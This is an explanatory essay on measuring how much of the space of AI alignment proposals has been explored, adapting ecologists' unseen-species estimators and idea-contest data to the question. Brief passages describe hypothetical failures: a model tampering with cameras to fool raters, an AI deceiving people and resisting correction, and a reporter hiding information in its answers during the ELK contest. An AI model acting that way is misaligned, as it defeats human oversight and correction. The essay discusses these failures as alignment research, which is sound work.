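# Measuring how much of the space of AI alignment approaches has been explored

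## What it would mean to have covered the space of alignment approaches

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the goal as AI that does what people mean it to do, without harmful side effects, and that people can still oversee and control. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes models, uses a narrower definition, under which a system is aligned if it is trying to do what a human wants. Alignment is difficult because developers train modern models on examples and rewards instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and a model that behaves well wherever its developers look may behave differently where they cannot look.

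Researchers have proposed very different remedies. One is learning from human feedback. In a simple version that Paul Christiano describes in *My research methodology*, one model learns to predict what cameras will show after an action, people rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the system searches for plans with high predicted ratings. Other researchers try to extract a model's knowledge from its internal workings. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, to test methods of uncovering the word.

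Some researchers also try to prove mathematically how an agent will behave. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on research method, gives the quantilizer as a good example. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top-scoring tenth of what a trusted baseline (perhaps a person) would do, rather than taking the action with the highest score. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times the baseline's. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who supports the UK AI Security Institute's programme, thinks provable guarantees suit any setting where a solution must hold up under optimization pressure from a system searching hard for high scores.

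An approach is any such proposal described fully enough to be compared with another, and the approach space is the set of all approaches that anyone could propose at a stated level of detail. How much of that space people have already explored matters most to funders, because money spent looking for new approaches can't be spent developing known ones. The UK AI Security Institute set up an international fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in its first round, and the institute chose 60 of the applications, with £27 million available in total.

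OpenAI put $7.5 million into the fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explains that much of its own alignment effort goes into methods that scale with more capable models, and that independent exploratory work can "expand the space of ideas" in case today's dominant methods turn out not to scale. The value of that work as insurance depends on how much of the space is still unexplored, and alignment researchers, when surveyed, have doubted that the field covers the space. The question will come up again, though perhaps not soon. The institute first announced another round for summer 2026, but it has since written on the programme's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

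### Three meanings of coverage

"Coverage" could mean the share of all distinct approaches that somebody has found. It could also mean the probability that the next proposal will match one already seen, which statisticians call sample coverage. A funder may ultimately want to know the probability that a workable approach is among those found.

Ecologists already distinguish the share of species found from sample coverage, and they have formulas for estimating both when the total number of species in a forest is unknown. *Quantifying sample completeness and comparing diversities among assemblages* (Chao, Kubota and colleagues, 2020) presents a family of measures with an adjustable number, q. At q = 0 the measure ignores abundance and equals the number of species observed divided by the true number. At q = 1 each species counts in proportion to its abundance, and the measure equals sample coverage.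 A survey that recorded every common tree but missed a hundred rare orchids would score low at q = 0 and very high at q = 1.

A toy example shows how much the quantities can differ. Suppose the approach space holds exactly ten approaches, A to J, and one research community produces all the proposals. Most of its members think along similar lines, so they propose A, B and C constantly and the other seven hardly ever. Suppose also that at most one of the ten would work, and that A, B and C are less likely to work than the others because people have studied them longest and found faults in them.

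| Approach | Share of the community's proposals | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 4% |
| B | 30% | 4% |
| C | 18% | 4% |
| D to J, each | 1% | 8% |

The approaches' chances of working add up to 68%, which leaves a 32% chance that nothing in the space works. If the community has so far proposed only A, B and C, many times over, it has found 30% of the approaches. Its sample coverage is 93%, since 93 of the next 100 proposals should be A, B or C again. The chance that at least one of these three works is 12%.

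Further search raises the three numbers at different rates. With seven approaches unseen at 1% each, the community needs about 14 more proposals on average to produce a new one, then about 17 for the next and 20 for the one after that. After these 51 or so proposals, the share found has doubled to 60% and the chance of holding a workable approach has tripled to 36%, but sample coverage has risen only from 93% to 96%. Seeing all seven would take about 259 proposals on average. In this example, sample coverage can be above 90% while most of the value still lies outside the sample.

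The 12% in the example depends on a judgement of how good the approaches are, so counting proposals can't produce it. Christiano makes a related judgement in *My research methodology*. He guesses that there is a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story of how it leads to an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. His figure concerns what a search may yet find, while the 12% concerns what one has already found. Looking as if it works is also a weaker standard than working. Christiano says that the upper end of his range rests largely on optimistic intuitions, and an estimate of this kind can hardly rest on much besides intuition at present.

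The funder's choice depends on both sample coverage and the chance that the known approaches work. In the example, developing A, B and C has at most a 12% chance of success. One more proposal from the same community has a 7% chance of being new, and a new approach would have an 8% chance of working, so the proposal has a little over a 0.5% chance of adding an approach that works. If the 12% were 80%, development would be the obvious use of the money, while paying the same people for more proposals would make sense if sample coverage were 20% instead of 93%. With the numbers in the example, the funder may do better to pay a different set of people for proposals.

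### When two proposals count as one

The example assumed that anyone could tell A from B. Real proposals aren't labeled, so counting them requires a matching rule, a stated test for when to treat two proposals as the same approach. The count depends heavily on how fine the rule is, as the way researchers arrive at proposals shows.

In the builder-breaker procedure, a builder proposes a method and a breaker looks for a case where it would fail. The builder then repairs or replaces the method, and the breaker tries again.

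Christiano plays both parts himself. As breaker, he argues that the predictive model in the human-feedback scheme above may come to understand the world better than the people rating its videos. The system may then find a plan that tampers with the cameras so that the raters see a good outcome that isn't real. A natural repair is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they would miss, as two well-known proposals do. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems that have already learned from human feedback help people evaluate the next, more capable system.

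Debate and recursive reward modelling are one approach under the coarse rule "both train AI assistants to help people evaluate AI", but clearly two under the finer rule "an engineer would run the same training procedure". Christiano groups them with some related methods as a single family because he can describe one way they could all fail. The model may know things, such as what code is running on a computer out of the cameras' sight, that no assistant can break into pieces for a person to check. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) counts them both ways in one table. It lists debate among DeepMind's methods and recursive reward modelling as OpenAI's, but names "scalable oversight" (supervising systems that outperform their supervisors) as a problem both companies work on.

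The right rule depends on the purpose of the count. A funder who wants bets that will not all fail together should count approaches that would fail together as one, while someone deciding which experiment to run needs the finer count. Either way, the rule has to be chosen before the counting starts, and any figure for coverage should be reported with the rule used. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project might contain several hundred approaches under a fine rule and a few dozen under a coarse one.

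The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, used something close to a written rule in its contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report honestly what it knows. Under the rule in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry qualified if the breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat it. The organisers later sorted the 197 entries into families by the counterexample that defeated them (*ELK prize results*). Proposals in one family train the "reporter", the model meant to answer honestly, by rewarding it when its answers are useful to a second AI. In most versions the second AI had to guess the internal activations of the model under study; in others it had to do a task in the physical world, such as defending sensors against tampering. The organisers grouped these versions together because they were "conceptually similar" and met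 the same difficulty, which was that the reporter could hide extra information in the wording of its answers.

Victoria Krakovna, with Varma and Kumar, won a prize in the same family for yet another design. They made the model's predictor depend on the reporter's output, so that a reporter that only repeated what a human would believe would lose information the predictor needs. An engineer would be unlikely to call this the same method as the sensor-defence version.

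Sorting proposals by counterexample also requires a rule for deciding when two counterexamples count as the same. The Alignment Research Center ran into this problem with proposals that restrict how much of the predictor the reporter may read. Some of these failed to a counterexample that was technically new but identical in structure to an old one, and the organisers found it ambiguous whether such proposals deserved a prize.

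### An exhausted space and an exhausted generating process

Sample coverage always depends on the process that generates the proposals, meaning the people or models that produce them, with their training and instructions. In the toy example, a second community might make proposals that fall evenly on all ten approaches. The space is the same and the approaches already found are still A, B and C, but sample coverage is 93% for the first community and 30% for the second. A single proposal from the second community has a 70% chance of being new and about a 5.6% chance of being both new and workable, ten times the figure for the first community.

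If the first community would never think of I or J, its richness, the total number of distinct approaches it could ever produce, is eight. Once it has produced all eight, it has reached saturation, meaning that more searching by the same people yields nothing new. Sample coverage is then 100%, even though the space also contains I and J. Statistics computed from the community's own proposals cannot show this gap, because I and J are not among those proposals.

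The ELK contest shows how hard it is to tell the two conditions apart in practice. In announcing it, the Alignment Research Center wrote that it had explored only a small fraction of a large space of possible training strategies. Most of the entries, at a high level, explored approaches that the organisers had already considered. This is consistent with the space being smaller than the organisers had thought, but also with contestants searching it the same way the organisers had, because they had all read the same technical report and list of counterexamples to avoid.

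There are some signs that the field as a whole produces some kinds of approach more readily than others. *You Are What You Eat* observes that most current alignment methods work by shaping the data a model learns from. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which analyses 94 alignment papers, argues that the literature has barely examined what human values are and whose values should count. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* warns that it covers some topics in more detail than others largely because of where the institute's staff and collaborators have worked so far. This evidence is only suggestive, because a neglected question does not necessarily mean that an approach is missing. For example, philosophers could settle whose values matter without giving anyone a new way to train a model.

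A more direct test is to change the process that generates approaches and see whether new ones appear. Funders are already changing this process, though they aren't counting the approaches that result. The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, invites people from fields that may never have considered alignment, and the grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. If outsiders like these kept arriving at familiar approaches, that would strengthen the case that the space is nearly exhausted, but it wouldn't prove it, since newcomers tend to start from the same introductory reading.

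Instructions affect which proposals people generate as much as recruitment does, and the builder-breaker procedure is a set of instructions. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* presents it as a way of mapping the space of proposals, and recommends counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. A commenter on the essay objected that people who keep assuming speculative dangers end up in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space", having dismissed simple methods, such as ordinary reinforcement learning from a good starting point, that experiments might have shown to work. The essayist replied that a builder may argue against a counterexample, and that a sensible search returns to branches it had set aside. That is true of the procedure at its best, but if people don't return to those branches, a count of their proposals will show an empty region even though nobody has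 shown that it contains no workable approaches.

To learn that the space itself is exhausted, we would need an argument that covers proposals nobody has made. Christiano writes that if all his algorithms looked doomed and he could not think of a new one, he would try to combine the separate failure stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible. He regards that as a second way for his research to succeed, though when he wrote the essay he did not yet see any good reason to think alignment impossible.

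## How ecologists estimate what they have not yet found

Sample coverage depends on what has not yet been found, but ecologists routinely estimate it for animals using only a record of which species they caught and how often. The same formulas could apply to alignment proposals if each proposal were treated as a captured animal and each approach as a species. Researchers have already tried the formulas on product ideas, though ideas satisfy the underlying assumptions less well than animals do.

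### The chance that the next find is new

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the basic method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. They needed the true frequencies of rare code elements, including elements that had not yet appeared in any intercepted message.

Suppose a collector has caught n beetles. If a beetle is the only one of its species in the catch, it would have been a new find had it been caught last. This is true of f₁ of the n beetles, where f₁ is the number of singletons (species caught exactly once), so the chance that the next beetle belongs to a new species is about f₁/n. This is the Good-Turing estimate, and one minus it is the estimated sample coverage. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the estimate this way, by leaving out one observation at a time.

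The estimate of what is new runs slightly high on average, because each check compares a beetle with n − 1 others, and a smaller collection misses a little more. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), the average excess is always below 1/n. A refinement by the statistician Anne Chao and the ecologist Lou Jost, which Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2013), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, set out, also uses f₂, the number of doubletons:

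coverage ≈ 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

The second factor is close to 1 in most large samples, but it matters in small ones. With 20 proposals, five singletons and five doubletons, it raises the estimate from 75% to about 77%.

Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, applied the method to beetles that the ecologist Daniel Janzen had collected at two sites in Osa, Costa Rica. One site was old growth, and the other was second growth, vegetation that had grown back after disturbance.

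| | Second growth | Old growth |
|---|---|---|
| Beetles caught (n) | 976 | 237 |
| Species seen | 140 | 112 |
| Singletons (f₁) | 70 | 84 |
| Doubletons (f₂) | 17 | 10 |
| Estimated sample coverage | 93% | 65% |
| Estimated minimum number of species (Chao1) | 284 | 463 |

At the second-growth site, 70 of the 976 beetles were the only ones of their species, so about 7% of further beetles should belong to species not yet found there. At the old-growth site, 84 of 237 were the only ones of their species, which gives an estimate of 35%. The refinement changes each estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The old-growth sample contains fewer species, but a far larger share of the beetles at that site belong to species missing from the sample.

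### How many kinds remain

Extending the same reasoning gives the last row of the table. Removing a beetle that belongs to a doubleton leaves its species with exactly one specimen. There are 2f₂ such beetles, so the chance that the next beetle matches a current singleton is about 2f₂/n. Dividing this by the number of singletons, f₁, gives each an average frequency of about 2f₂/(nf₁). For the old-growth site that is 0.10%, well below a singleton's 0.42% share of the sample (1 of 237 beetles).

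All the unseen species together have a frequency of about f₁/n. An average unseen species should be no commoner than an average singleton, since otherwise the collector would probably have caught it. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the smallest plausible number of unseen species:

unseen species ≥ (f₁/n) ÷ (2f₂/(nf₁)) = f₁²/(2f₂)

Adding this to the number seen gives the Chao1 estimate, named after Anne Chao. The exact formula multiplies the unseen part by (n − 1)/n, which lowers the old-growth total from 465 to 463. If there are no doubletons, f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 replaces f₁²/(2f₂). Common species contribute nothing to the unseen part, because a species caught 40 times carries almost no information about species not yet caught.

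Estimates of the total are much less precise than estimates of coverage. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) gives a formula for a 95% confidence interval. For the beetle counts, the interval is about 281 to 844 species for old growth and about 214 to 421 for second growth. The old-growth site probably has more species, but these totals alone don't show that it does, because the intervals overlap and both estimates are minimums.

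Ecologists often have only lists of the species present in each trap or survey, not counts of individuals. Chao2, the version for such lists, adds (T − 1)/T × Q₁²/(2Q₂) to the number of species seen, where T is the number of lists, Q₁ is the number of species on exactly one list, and Q₂ is the number on exactly two. Ecologists prefer lists when individuals are hard to tell apart, as in clonal plants or a large flock. Lists would suit alignment proposals for a similar reason, since a research group may have an idea once and publish it in six papers. If each group's output is one list, Chao2 counts the idea only once for that group.

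An older estimate, Lincoln-Petersen, works with only two lists. Suppose two groups each write down 30 approaches without consulting each other, and 12 appear on both lists. The second group found 12 of the first group's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all approaches, its 30 are 40% of the total, so the total is 75. In general, the estimate is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap. Chao2 reduces to the same formula when the two lists are equally long. Someone could apply this formula to two published lists of research agendas, although the people who write such lists have usually read each other's work.

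### Comparing samples of different sizes

An accumulation curve plots the number of distinct species found against the number of individuals examined. The order in which individuals arrive makes the raw curve jagged, so ecologists smooth it by rarefaction, which calculates the average number of species in random subsamples of each smaller size. The slope at the right-hand end of the smoothed curve is exactly f₁/n, because removing one individual at random loses a species only if that individual was a singleton. A flattening curve and a high Good-Turing coverage are therefore the same evidence, and citing them as separate signs of saturation counts it twice.

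Rarefaction also lets ecologists compare samples of unequal size. Traditionally, they cut the larger sample down to the size of the smaller one. In Chao and Jost's tables, a random 237 of the second-growth beetles would contain about 70 species, against 112 in the old-growth sample, so the old-growth site looks 1.6 times as rich. But those 237 second-growth beetles would cover 85% of their community, while the old-growth beetles cover 65% of theirs. A random 56 of the second-growth beetles would reach 65% coverage and contain about 31 species. At equal coverage, the old-growth site is 3.6 times as rich, with a standard error of about 0.2.

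The gap between 1.6 and 3.6 arises because a sample of fixed size covers a smaller share of a richer community. Suppose one group of researchers draws on 10 equally likely approaches and another draws on 20. After ten proposals each, the groups will have produced on average about 6.5 and 8.0 distinct approaches, so the second looks only 23% richer. If each group continues until it has covered 65% of its range, the counts are 6.5 and 13, which gives the true ratio of 2. The same problem would affect a comparison of an old research community that has made thousands of proposals with a new one that has made fifty. Comparing equal numbers of proposals would hide most of the difference in richness between the communities, and comparing unequal numbers could make the richer one look poorer.

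### How far a forecast can reach

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Fisher found an answer, which Good and George Toulmin later improved. Their formula alternately adds and subtracts the counts, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, which gives 75 new species for Corbet's table. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) retells the story and shows how far ahead such forecasts can reach. Applied to the beetle counts, the same formula predicts about 78 new species from another 237 beetles at the old-growth site, and about 52 from another 976 at the second-growth site.

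For a further sample t times as large as the first, the formula becomes tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ and so on. It works well up to t = 1, where its typical error is on the order of the square root of n. Above t = 1 it soon becomes useless because the powers of t grow so quickly. At t = 2, the single old-growth species caught 42 times would subtract 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, species from the forecast.

Orlitsky and colleagues stabilize the formula by cutting the sum off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, which makes most of the errors cancel. They prove that such forecasts can reach a t proportional to the logarithm of n, and that no method can reach further without additional assumptions. The error still grows quickly as t approaches that limit. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) gives the best possible error rate. At that rate, ignoring constants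 and logarithmic factors, a forecast from 200 proposals could be off by around 14 approaches for the next 200 proposals and around 160 for the next 600. These figures are for the worst case over all possible distributions, but nobody knows the distribution for alignment proposals.

In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) shows that for t up to 1, the original formula's worst-case squared error is at most twice the smallest that any method in a broad, natural class can achieve. He also provides prediction intervals for the formula. For distant forecasts, he follows earlier researchers in assuming a power law, meaning that the frequencies of ever rarer species fall off in a regular way. If S species have been found so far, the predicted number of new species is then S × [(1 + t)^(f₁/S) − 1].

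The old-growth beetles show how much that assumption matters. For a doubled sample of 474 beetles, Good and Toulmin's formula predicts a total of about 190 species and the power law about 188. A third method, which extends the accumulation curve until it levels off at the Chao1 estimate, predicts 187. At ten times the original sample, the third method predicts about 422 species and the power law about 630. The data provide barely any basis for choosing between these two predictions, because the difference depends on species too rare to appear among the original 237 beetles. Chao and Colwell advise against extrapolating species counts beyond double the original sample. By that standard, the 800 applications to the Alignment Project could support a forecast for the next 800 from similar applicants, but not for the next 8,000.

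### Where ideas differ from beetles

Reliable identification is probably the hardest assumption to meet. If a collector mistakes a common beetle for something new, the error creates a species with exactly one specimen, and the estimates depend most on these singletons. Suppose 200 proposals contain 40 approaches, of which ten are singletons and ten are doubletons. Estimated coverage is 95%, and Chao1 is 45. Now suppose that 20 of the proposals repeat popular approaches in unfamiliar vocabulary, and the person matching them counts each as a new approach. There now appear to be 60 approaches, 30 of them singletons. Coverage falls to 85% and Chao1 rises to 105, although none of the 20 is new. The opposite error, merging different approaches, removes singletons and makes the search look more complete than it is.

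Microbiologists face this problem on a large scale because errors in reading DNA look like new organisms. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, examined viral DNA from pig faeces in which 8,025 of 9,988 sequences were singletons. The Chao1 estimate was 62,057 kinds. They then replaced the singleton count with an estimate based on the numbers of kinds seen two, three and four times, which reduced the count to 2,831 and the Chao1 estimate to 10,261. This correction needs reliable counts of kinds seen three and four times, which a few hundred proposals would rarely provide. It would cut the 84 old-growth singletons to about 27, but that figure would depend on only four species caught three times and three caught four times. For proposals, it would be safer to have several people apply the matching rule separately and to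 check every singleton by hand.

The formulas also assume that draws are independent, but researchers read one another, share supervisors and turn to whatever problem is fashionable. Pananjady and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which each draw repeats the previous one with a fixed probability. If that probability is 90% and the number of possible kinds is very large compared with the sample, Good-Turing coverage is at least 90% on average while at least three quarters of the probability is still unseen. Copying reduces the number of singletons, which makes coverage look too high and richness too low. Lincoln-Petersen also underestimates the number of approaches when two groups have learned from the same introductory reading, because the shared reading makes their lists overlap more.

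Two methods partly correct for finds that are not independent. In the leave-one-out check, Pananjady and colleagues remove a draw's neighbours along with the draw itself, so that only matches further away in the sequence count. For proposals, one might leave out everything from the same laboratory or the same month. Eriksson instead treats whole batches of finds as the independent units. If several divers report the same fish, for example, the repeated sightings are no evidence that the species is common, so the whole dive should be one batch. For ideas, a workshop or a team could count as one batch. This doesn't help if the batches are very uneven, as in Eriksson's example of animals that all live in a single cave, where a collector finds either all of them or none. An academic discipline that has never looked at alignment could similarly hold many approaches that would be found together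 or not at all.

Contests bias the estimates in the opposite direction from copying. Entrants in the ELK contest knew which kinds of proposal the organisers had already defeated, and had reason not to submit them. When people hold back familiar ideas, singletons (ideas that appear only once) become more common. Estimated coverage is then too low, and estimated richness too high, to reflect what those people would think of unprompted. Copying and avoidance probably both affect alignment research, and researchers can't tell from counts of proposals which has the stronger effect.

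For Chao1 to be accurate, only the rare species need to have similar chances of capture. The common ones can differ by any amount. In the earlier toy example, three approaches made up 93% of a community's proposals and seven others made up 1% each. A sample of 100 proposals would be expected to contain about 2.6 singletons and 1.3 doubletons. Chao1 would then estimate 2.6 unseen approaches, which is correct because the seven are equally rare. If a hundred more approaches with a 0.01% chance each took 1% of proposals from the most common approach, the expected number of singletons would rise only to 3.6 and the estimate to about 5, while the true number of unseen approaches would be about 102.

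The estimate of sample coverage remains almost as accurate after this change. The estimated and true chances that the next proposal is new are both 3.6%. When that chance is very small, though, an estimate can be off by a large factor, and no estimator can avoid this for every possible distribution. For a funder, coverage is the figure to rely on, and Chao1 is a lower bound. Neither includes approaches that the community would never propose.

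Most of these methods assume a closed population, in which no species arrive or disappear during the count, but ideas do both. Suppose 75 approaches are current on each of two dates, but between the dates researchers drop 25 and take up 25 new ones. Two random lists of 30, one from each date, would share about eight approaches, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be about 112, which is more than the 75 current on either date and more than the 100 current on at least one of them. If approaches only arrive and never disappear, the error is different.

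### A space that grows as people explore it

People can think of some approaches only after others exist. For example, nobody could propose debate as a fix for learning from human feedback before that method existed. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "the adjacent possible" for the things one step away from what already exists, and each discovery enlarges it.

In *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013), Tria, Loreto and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model. They first looked at four records of human activity: words in texts, songs played online, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags on shared files. In all four, the number of distinct items grew as a power of the length of the record, with an exponent below 1, so new items kept appearing but at a falling rate. Linguists know this pattern as Heaps' law.

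The model is an urn of coloured balls. At each step someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. If the colour has never been drawn before, the person also adds ν + 1 balls of colours new to the urn. When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of colours found grows roughly as the number of draws to the power ν/ρ. When ν is larger than ρ, it grows in proportion to the number of draws, so the rate of finding new colours doesn't fall towards zero.

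With ν = 7 and ρ = 10, we can assume for simplicity that the number of colours found is exactly the number of draws raised to the power 0.7. Each discovery uses up one unseen colour and adds eight, so the number of unseen colours rises by seven. The figures below ignore the balls in the urn at the start.

| Draws so far | Colours found | Chance that the next draw is new | Colours in the urn not yet drawn |
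|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 18% | 176 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 8.8% | 881 |
| 10,000 | 631 | 4.4% | 4,417 |

Each time the number of draws increases tenfold, the novelty rate halves, as it might in a field that was running out of ideas. But the number of undiscovered colours increases fivefold, and the share of available colours that someone has drawn stays near one in eight.

Good-Turing also underestimates the chance of finding a new colour in this urn. In the long run, about 39% of the colours found are singletons. After 1,000 draws there are about 49 of them, so Good-Turing gives a 4.9% chance that the next draw is a new colour, when the true chance is 8.8%. The leave-one-out check assumes that the order of the draws doesn't matter. In this urn it does, because a colour found early has had most of the draws in which to reappear and is seldom still a singleton, even though it was new when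 it was first drawn. The usual estimate therefore overstates coverage when new approaches keep arriving.

It is hard to tell from the data whether a space is growing in this way. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares the model with an older urn by the mathematician Fred Hoppe, in which new colours appear but don't lead to others. The number of colours found in Hoppe's urn grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws, so it doesn't follow a power law. But a power-law curve can arise even when discoveries don't trigger further discoveries. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, shows that Heaps' law also appears when someone samples a fixed, finite collection in which a few items are very common and a great many are rare. The curve must eventually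 level off, but in most of the datasets the paper examined, the samples were too small to show this. A few hundred alignment proposals could easily follow the same curve whether the approach space is fixed or growing.

Tria and colleagues have better evidence for triggering in the timing of events. Related items, such as songs by the same artist, came closer together in the real records than in randomly reshuffled versions. One could run the same test on dated alignment proposals to see whether new approaches from one family arrive in bunches. Bunching would still be ambiguous, because researchers who follow fashions through a fixed space of approaches would also produce it. Even in the music data, a novelty was only a song that a user hadn't played before, and most of those songs presumably existed already.

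If the proposals are dated, a simpler precaution is to measure the novelty rate directly, as the share of the latest 100 proposals that match no earlier one. This works even if the order of the proposals matters. In the urn after 1,000 draws, the share would be about 9%, give or take 3 percentage points, while the Good-Turing estimate is 5%. The share still depends on the matching rule, and it doesn't estimate how many approaches remain to be found.

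## How often independent people propose the same idea in contests

The ecologists' formulas suit idea contests better than they suit a research literature. Entrants all answer the same question within a few weeks, mostly without seeing each other's answers, so a repeated idea is more likely to have been found independently than copied. Two researchers have measured repetition closely in a large collection of product ideas, and one alignment contest drew enough entries for a rougher estimate.

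### Repetition among 1,368 product ideas

In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (2011), Kornish and Ulrich studied five sets of ideas from 279 students in courses on product development and innovation. About half of the students were mid-career professionals. Each student worked alone and typically submitted five ideas, each with a title and a few sentences. One idea was a service to seat single airline passengers near each other and recommend matches.

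To count repeats, Kornish and Ulrich had to decide which ideas were the same. A set of 290 ideas contains 41,905 pairs, and they estimated that getting three judgements on every pair in all five sets would take 2,500 hours. Instead, they gave 230 paid student raters lists of 68 to 85 ideas. Each rater grouped the ideas that seemed similar, using their own sense of similarity, then marked any that were "identical or essentially identical". The lists overlapped, so an average of about four raters saw each pair. Kornish and Ulrich ignored the largest 5% of the "identical" groups because one rater had put 49 ideas into a single group.

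The study then used two rules to decide whether two ideas were the same. The strict rule required at least 70% of the raters who saw both ideas to call them identical, and the loose rule required at least 50%. For a pair that four raters saw, that means three votes under the strict rule and two under the loose rule.

Matches can form chains, in which A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C. One chain under the loose rule ran from a combined backpack and umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve. Kornish and Ulrich therefore counted a group of ideas as one only if every idea in it matched every other.

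Their model assumes that the students could produce T different ideas, all equally likely. After n proposals, the chance that nobody has yet proposed a particular idea is about e^(−n/T), and this is also the chance that the next proposal is new. Adding up these chances over N proposals gives the expected number of distinct ideas, u:

u = (1/a)(1 − e^(−aN)), where a = 1/T

In the set called New Products I, students proposed physical products for the college market. With N = 290 ideas, of which u = 271 were distinct, the equation gives a = 0.000473 and T = 2,115. A quicker calculation gives nearly the same T. The 290 ideas form 41,905 pairs, each with a 1/T chance of matching, and 19 ideas were repeats, so T is about 41,905/19, or 2,200.

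| Topic | Ideas | Distinct ideas (strict rule) | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 232 | 220 | 2,165 | 1,205–3,704 |
| Web-based products | 249 | 238 | 2,735 | 1,493–4,762 |
| New Products I | 290 | 271 | 2,115 | 1,333–3,333 |
| New Products II | 286 | 267 | 2,056 | 1,299–3,226 |
| Classroom technologies | 311 | 271 | 1,103 | 806–1,493 |

The intervals are wide, and only the classroom total differs from the others by a statistically significant amount. The classroom brief specified both a kind of solution (technology) and a place to use it, while the other briefs left more open.

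Some ideas are more likely than others, so Kornish and Ulrich repeated the estimates using the frequencies they had observed. The totals rose by only 4 to 10%, to 2,334 for New Products I. This small rise is less reassuring than it seems, because the observed frequencies hardly vary. In New Products I, the strict rule leaves 247 ideas unmatched and links the rest into 15 pairs, three groups of three and one group of four. That makes 266 groups, so there can be 271 distinct ideas only if all the groups of three and four were chains that broke up. The same arithmetic holds for the other three broad topics. No idea in any of the four topics came up three times with all three versions matching. If every observed idea has appeared only once or twice, the data can't show whether a thousand much rarer ones exist, so the totals are best treated as minimums.

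Kornish and Ulrich also checked whether repeats were artificially scarce because students avoided repeating themselves. In a simulation where each person gave five different ideas, the expected number of distinct ideas in New Products I was 271.3, compared with 271.0 when people could repeat themselves. The difference is small because a person giving only five ideas would rarely repeat one by chance.

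### The same ideas under different matching rules

Kornish and Ulrich don't report sample coverage or Chao1, but both can be calculated from their counts. In New Products I, 247 of the 290 ideas are singletons under the strict rule, so estimated coverage is about 15%, which means about 85% of further ideas from similar students would still have been new. Counting the 15 pairs as doubletons gives a Chao1 estimate of about 2,300, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,430 to 3,800. This is close to their own estimates of 2,115 and 2,334, as expected, because all three come from the same few matches.

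Under the loose rule, the number of singletons in New Products I falls to 197 out of 252 distinct ideas, and coverage rises to 32%. Kornish and Ulrich's equation then gives a total of about 1,000 ideas, less than half the strict figure, though the two rules differ only slightly in how many raters must agree.

The Chao1 estimate stays near 2,000. The loose rule joined some of the pairs to other ideas in longer chains, leaving only 11 pairs, and Chao1 rises when pairs are scarce. The equal-likelihood model also treats heavy repetition in the longer chains as evidence that few ideas exist, whereas Chao1 allows for a few popular ideas alongside many rare ones, which is probably closer to the truth for most kinds of proposal.

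The rule matters even more for a narrow topic. For classroom technologies, coverage is 32% under the strict rule and 75% under the loose one, and the estimated total falls from 1,103 to about 400. Someone who saw only one of these results might conclude that the students had barely begun the topic or had nearly finished it, depending on the rule.

Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the ideas more coarsely. They gave each pair a similarity score, built a tree that joined the most similar ideas first, and cut the tree at two levels. The finer cut grouped ideas that met the same specific need, such as a travel jewellery case and a compact traveller's kit. The coarser cut produced general categories such as travel. They then estimated the total number of groups at each level, counting each idea as one capture of its group.

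| Matching rule, New Products I | Kinds found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, by 70% of raters | 271 | 2,115 | 13% |
| Identical, by 50% of raters | 252 | about 1,000 | 25% |
| Same specific need | 147 | 225 | 65% |
| Same general category | 88 | 103 | 85% |

Every row describes the same 290 ideas. The coarse rows need some caution, because cutting a tree produces groups whether or not the ideas have any real structure. When Kornish and Ulrich shuffled the similarity scores at random, the coarser cut still produced about 109 groups on average, compared with 88 in the real data. The students' ideas cluster more than chance would predict, but the number of categories depends a good deal on the procedure.

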